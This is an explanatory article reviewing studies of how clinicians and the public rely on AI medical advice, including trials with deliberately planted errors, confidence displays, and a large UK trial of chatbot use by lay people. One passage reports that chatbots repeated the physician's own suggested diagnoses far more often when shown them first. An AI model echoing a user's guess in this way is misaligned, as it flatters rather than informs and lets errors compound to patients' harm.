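The cleanest way to measure how much people defer to an AI is to put deliberate errors in its advice. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 clinicians in 13 US states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level. Accuracy recovered little when the clinicians were also shown which parts of the X-ray the AI had used.

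Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a similar trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained errors. In one of these cases, a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, but the AI suggested ALS and cited muscle test results that the physicians had never received.

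The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with accurate advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, they differed by about 23 points on the three where one group's advice was flawed. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did so. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it, or how the physicians would have done alone, because there was no group without AI.

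Clinicians may not notice most errors even when their job is to check the text. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a simulation in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. A newer model would make fewer errors, but these results give no reason to expect clinicians to catch a larger share of them.

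Clinical experience affects how readily people follow incorrect AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* showed 20 residents in breast imaging correct and incorrect risk estimates. An advanced resident's odds of following an incorrect estimate were about an eleventh of an early-stage resident's. The 95% interval is wide, from about a third to a thirty-third, but even a third is a large difference. Using a system for longer may not have the same effect as clinical training. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. However, the researchers hadn't told the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and think the physicians probably assumed someone had.

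Studies that use an AI's natural errors can exaggerate how much clinicians defer to it, because the AI may fail on cases that are hard for everyone. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in the advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but some of that gap may exist because the cases the aid got wrong were harder. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians did worse on the X-rays that the AI got wrong even when they saw no AI prediction. Their accuracy on those X-rays was about the same with the AI's advice as without it, which suggests that the wrong advice did little harm.

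### Showing how sure the system is

Ideally, a displayed confidence would help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases. It states 90% confidence in 80 of them and is right in 72, and states 60% confidence in the other 20 and is right in 12. A clinician who always follows the advice gets 84 right. A clinician who is right 70% of the time unaided would do better to follow only the 90% advice and use their own judgment in the other 20 cases, which gives 72 + 14 = 86 right.

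That gain depends on the clinician being as accurate on the AI's uncertain cases as on the others. If those cases are harder for clinicians too, and the clinician gets only half of them right, the total is 72 + 10 = 82, and overriding the AI loses more correct answers than it gains. The AI's stated confidence must also separate right answers from wrong ones, which it did fairly well for GPT-5.5 on exam questions but hardly at all for several models reading images.

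The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies of conveying an AI's certainty to clinicians. In one, displaying this certainty improved diagnostic performance, but performance fell when the system conveyed high certainty, possibly because clinicians deferred to it. In the other, an explanation helped experts, but not non-experts, deal with low-certainty advice.

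A randomised trial with pharmacists found a different drawback. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checked mock prescriptions alone, with an AI that showed its uncertainty, or with one that didn't. Pharmacists whose AI didn't show its uncertainty could rely on it too much, especially when it missed a wrongly filled prescription. When the AI did show its uncertainty, pharmacists were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription that it had advised them to accept, even compared with pharmacists working alone.

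So the display made them more cautious but not more selective. A pharmacy might accept that, since rejecting a good prescription leads to a second check, while passing a bad one can poison someone. But it could get the same effect without displaying uncertainty, by lowering the AI's alarm threshold.

Measuring people's trust and confidence is a poor substitute for measuring whether they rely on the right advice. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. Showing the AI's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut their review time from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes help if the outlines are right, but a physician who trusts a faulty outline more and spends less time reviewing it is more likely to miss the error.

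Residents reading mammograms in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their classification in 9.7% of readings after seeing the AI's output, but changed their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. The residents did no second reading without the AI, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from looking again.

One study in the scoping review found that clinicians agreed with an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it gave the same kind of information neutrally. A clinic worried about staff deferring to the AI could therefore show a probability without an instruction, though staff might then ignore it, as the radiologists often did.

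### Forming an opinion first

Another approach is to withhold the advice until the clinician has recorded a judgement. W. Michael Brode recommends this in a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and asks developers to build it into their software. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) summarises a paper in that journal, apparently Brode's review, as arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out.

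Whether the two sets of errors cancel depends on how independent they are. If a physician and a chatbot are each wrong in 20% of cases, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 4%. Now suppose the physician mentions a suspected diagnosis and, when that diagnosis is wrong, the chatbot repeats it half the time, which reassures the physician. If the chatbot otherwise errs at its usual 20% rate, both are wrong in 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12% of cases.

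There is some evidence that chatbots echo the physician. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft had 70 US physicians work through written cases, with either the physician or the AI giving the first opinion. In 58 exchanges they examined, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been shown them, but only 3% of the time when the AI answered first. Physicians should therefore write down their own opinion but not show it to the AI before it answers.

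Having physicians make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice hasn't clearly improved decisions so far. In the same trial, reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first didn't raise their overall accuracy.

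In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a small study in Japan, asking physicians to consider whether to trust the AI didn't make their diagnoses more accurate. The ten physicians who were asked got 41.5% of diagnoses right, and the ten who weren't got 46%. Those who were asked judged correctly whether to trust the AI only 61.5% of the time, so it isn't surprising that the extra step achieved little. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

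*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises Adam Rodman and Laura Zwaan's argument that a biased model isn't necessarily defective, and that removing the bias from its output may not improve care. While other papers focus on the chatbot's errors, Rodman and Zwaan would ask whether the clinician and the AI together reason better than the clinician alone. The trials with planted errors can't be used to test this, because the errors make the AI worse than it normally is.

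### Members of the public

Patients are less able than clinicians to check the AI's advice, and they also decide what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, imagined being the patient, and chose an action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

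People who used chatbots chose the right action no more often than the control group. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

The models identified relevant conditions much more often than their users ultimately did. The table shows how often, in per cent, at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

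| | Model given the full scenario | Model in conversation with a user | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | under 34.5 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | under 34.5 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | under 34.5 |

The second column is on average about 26 percentage points lower than the first, largely because users left out important facts. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

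Accuracy drops by at least another 34 points after the model has named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists were 38.7% correct, so their choices were little better than picking from the suggestions at random. A useful probability for each condition might help users choose, but they seem to have judged the model's confidence by its tone. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

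Better communication alone wouldn't have fixed the choice of action. Given the full scenario, the models almost always named a relevant condition but recommended the right action in only 56.3% of cases. Naming a relevant condition is easier, since one correct entry in a list is enough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models often failed to turn a plausible diagnosis into the right recommendation.

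Developers can't replace this kind of trial with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real users did. The simulated results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

The trial took place in late 2024 with paid volunteers who weren't ill or frightened. Current models are much more accurate, and one that asked good follow-up questions could recover much of what users leave out. It would still have to present its answer so that people pick the right condition from the list and act on it, and higher accuracy on a complete case description doesn't guarantee that they will.
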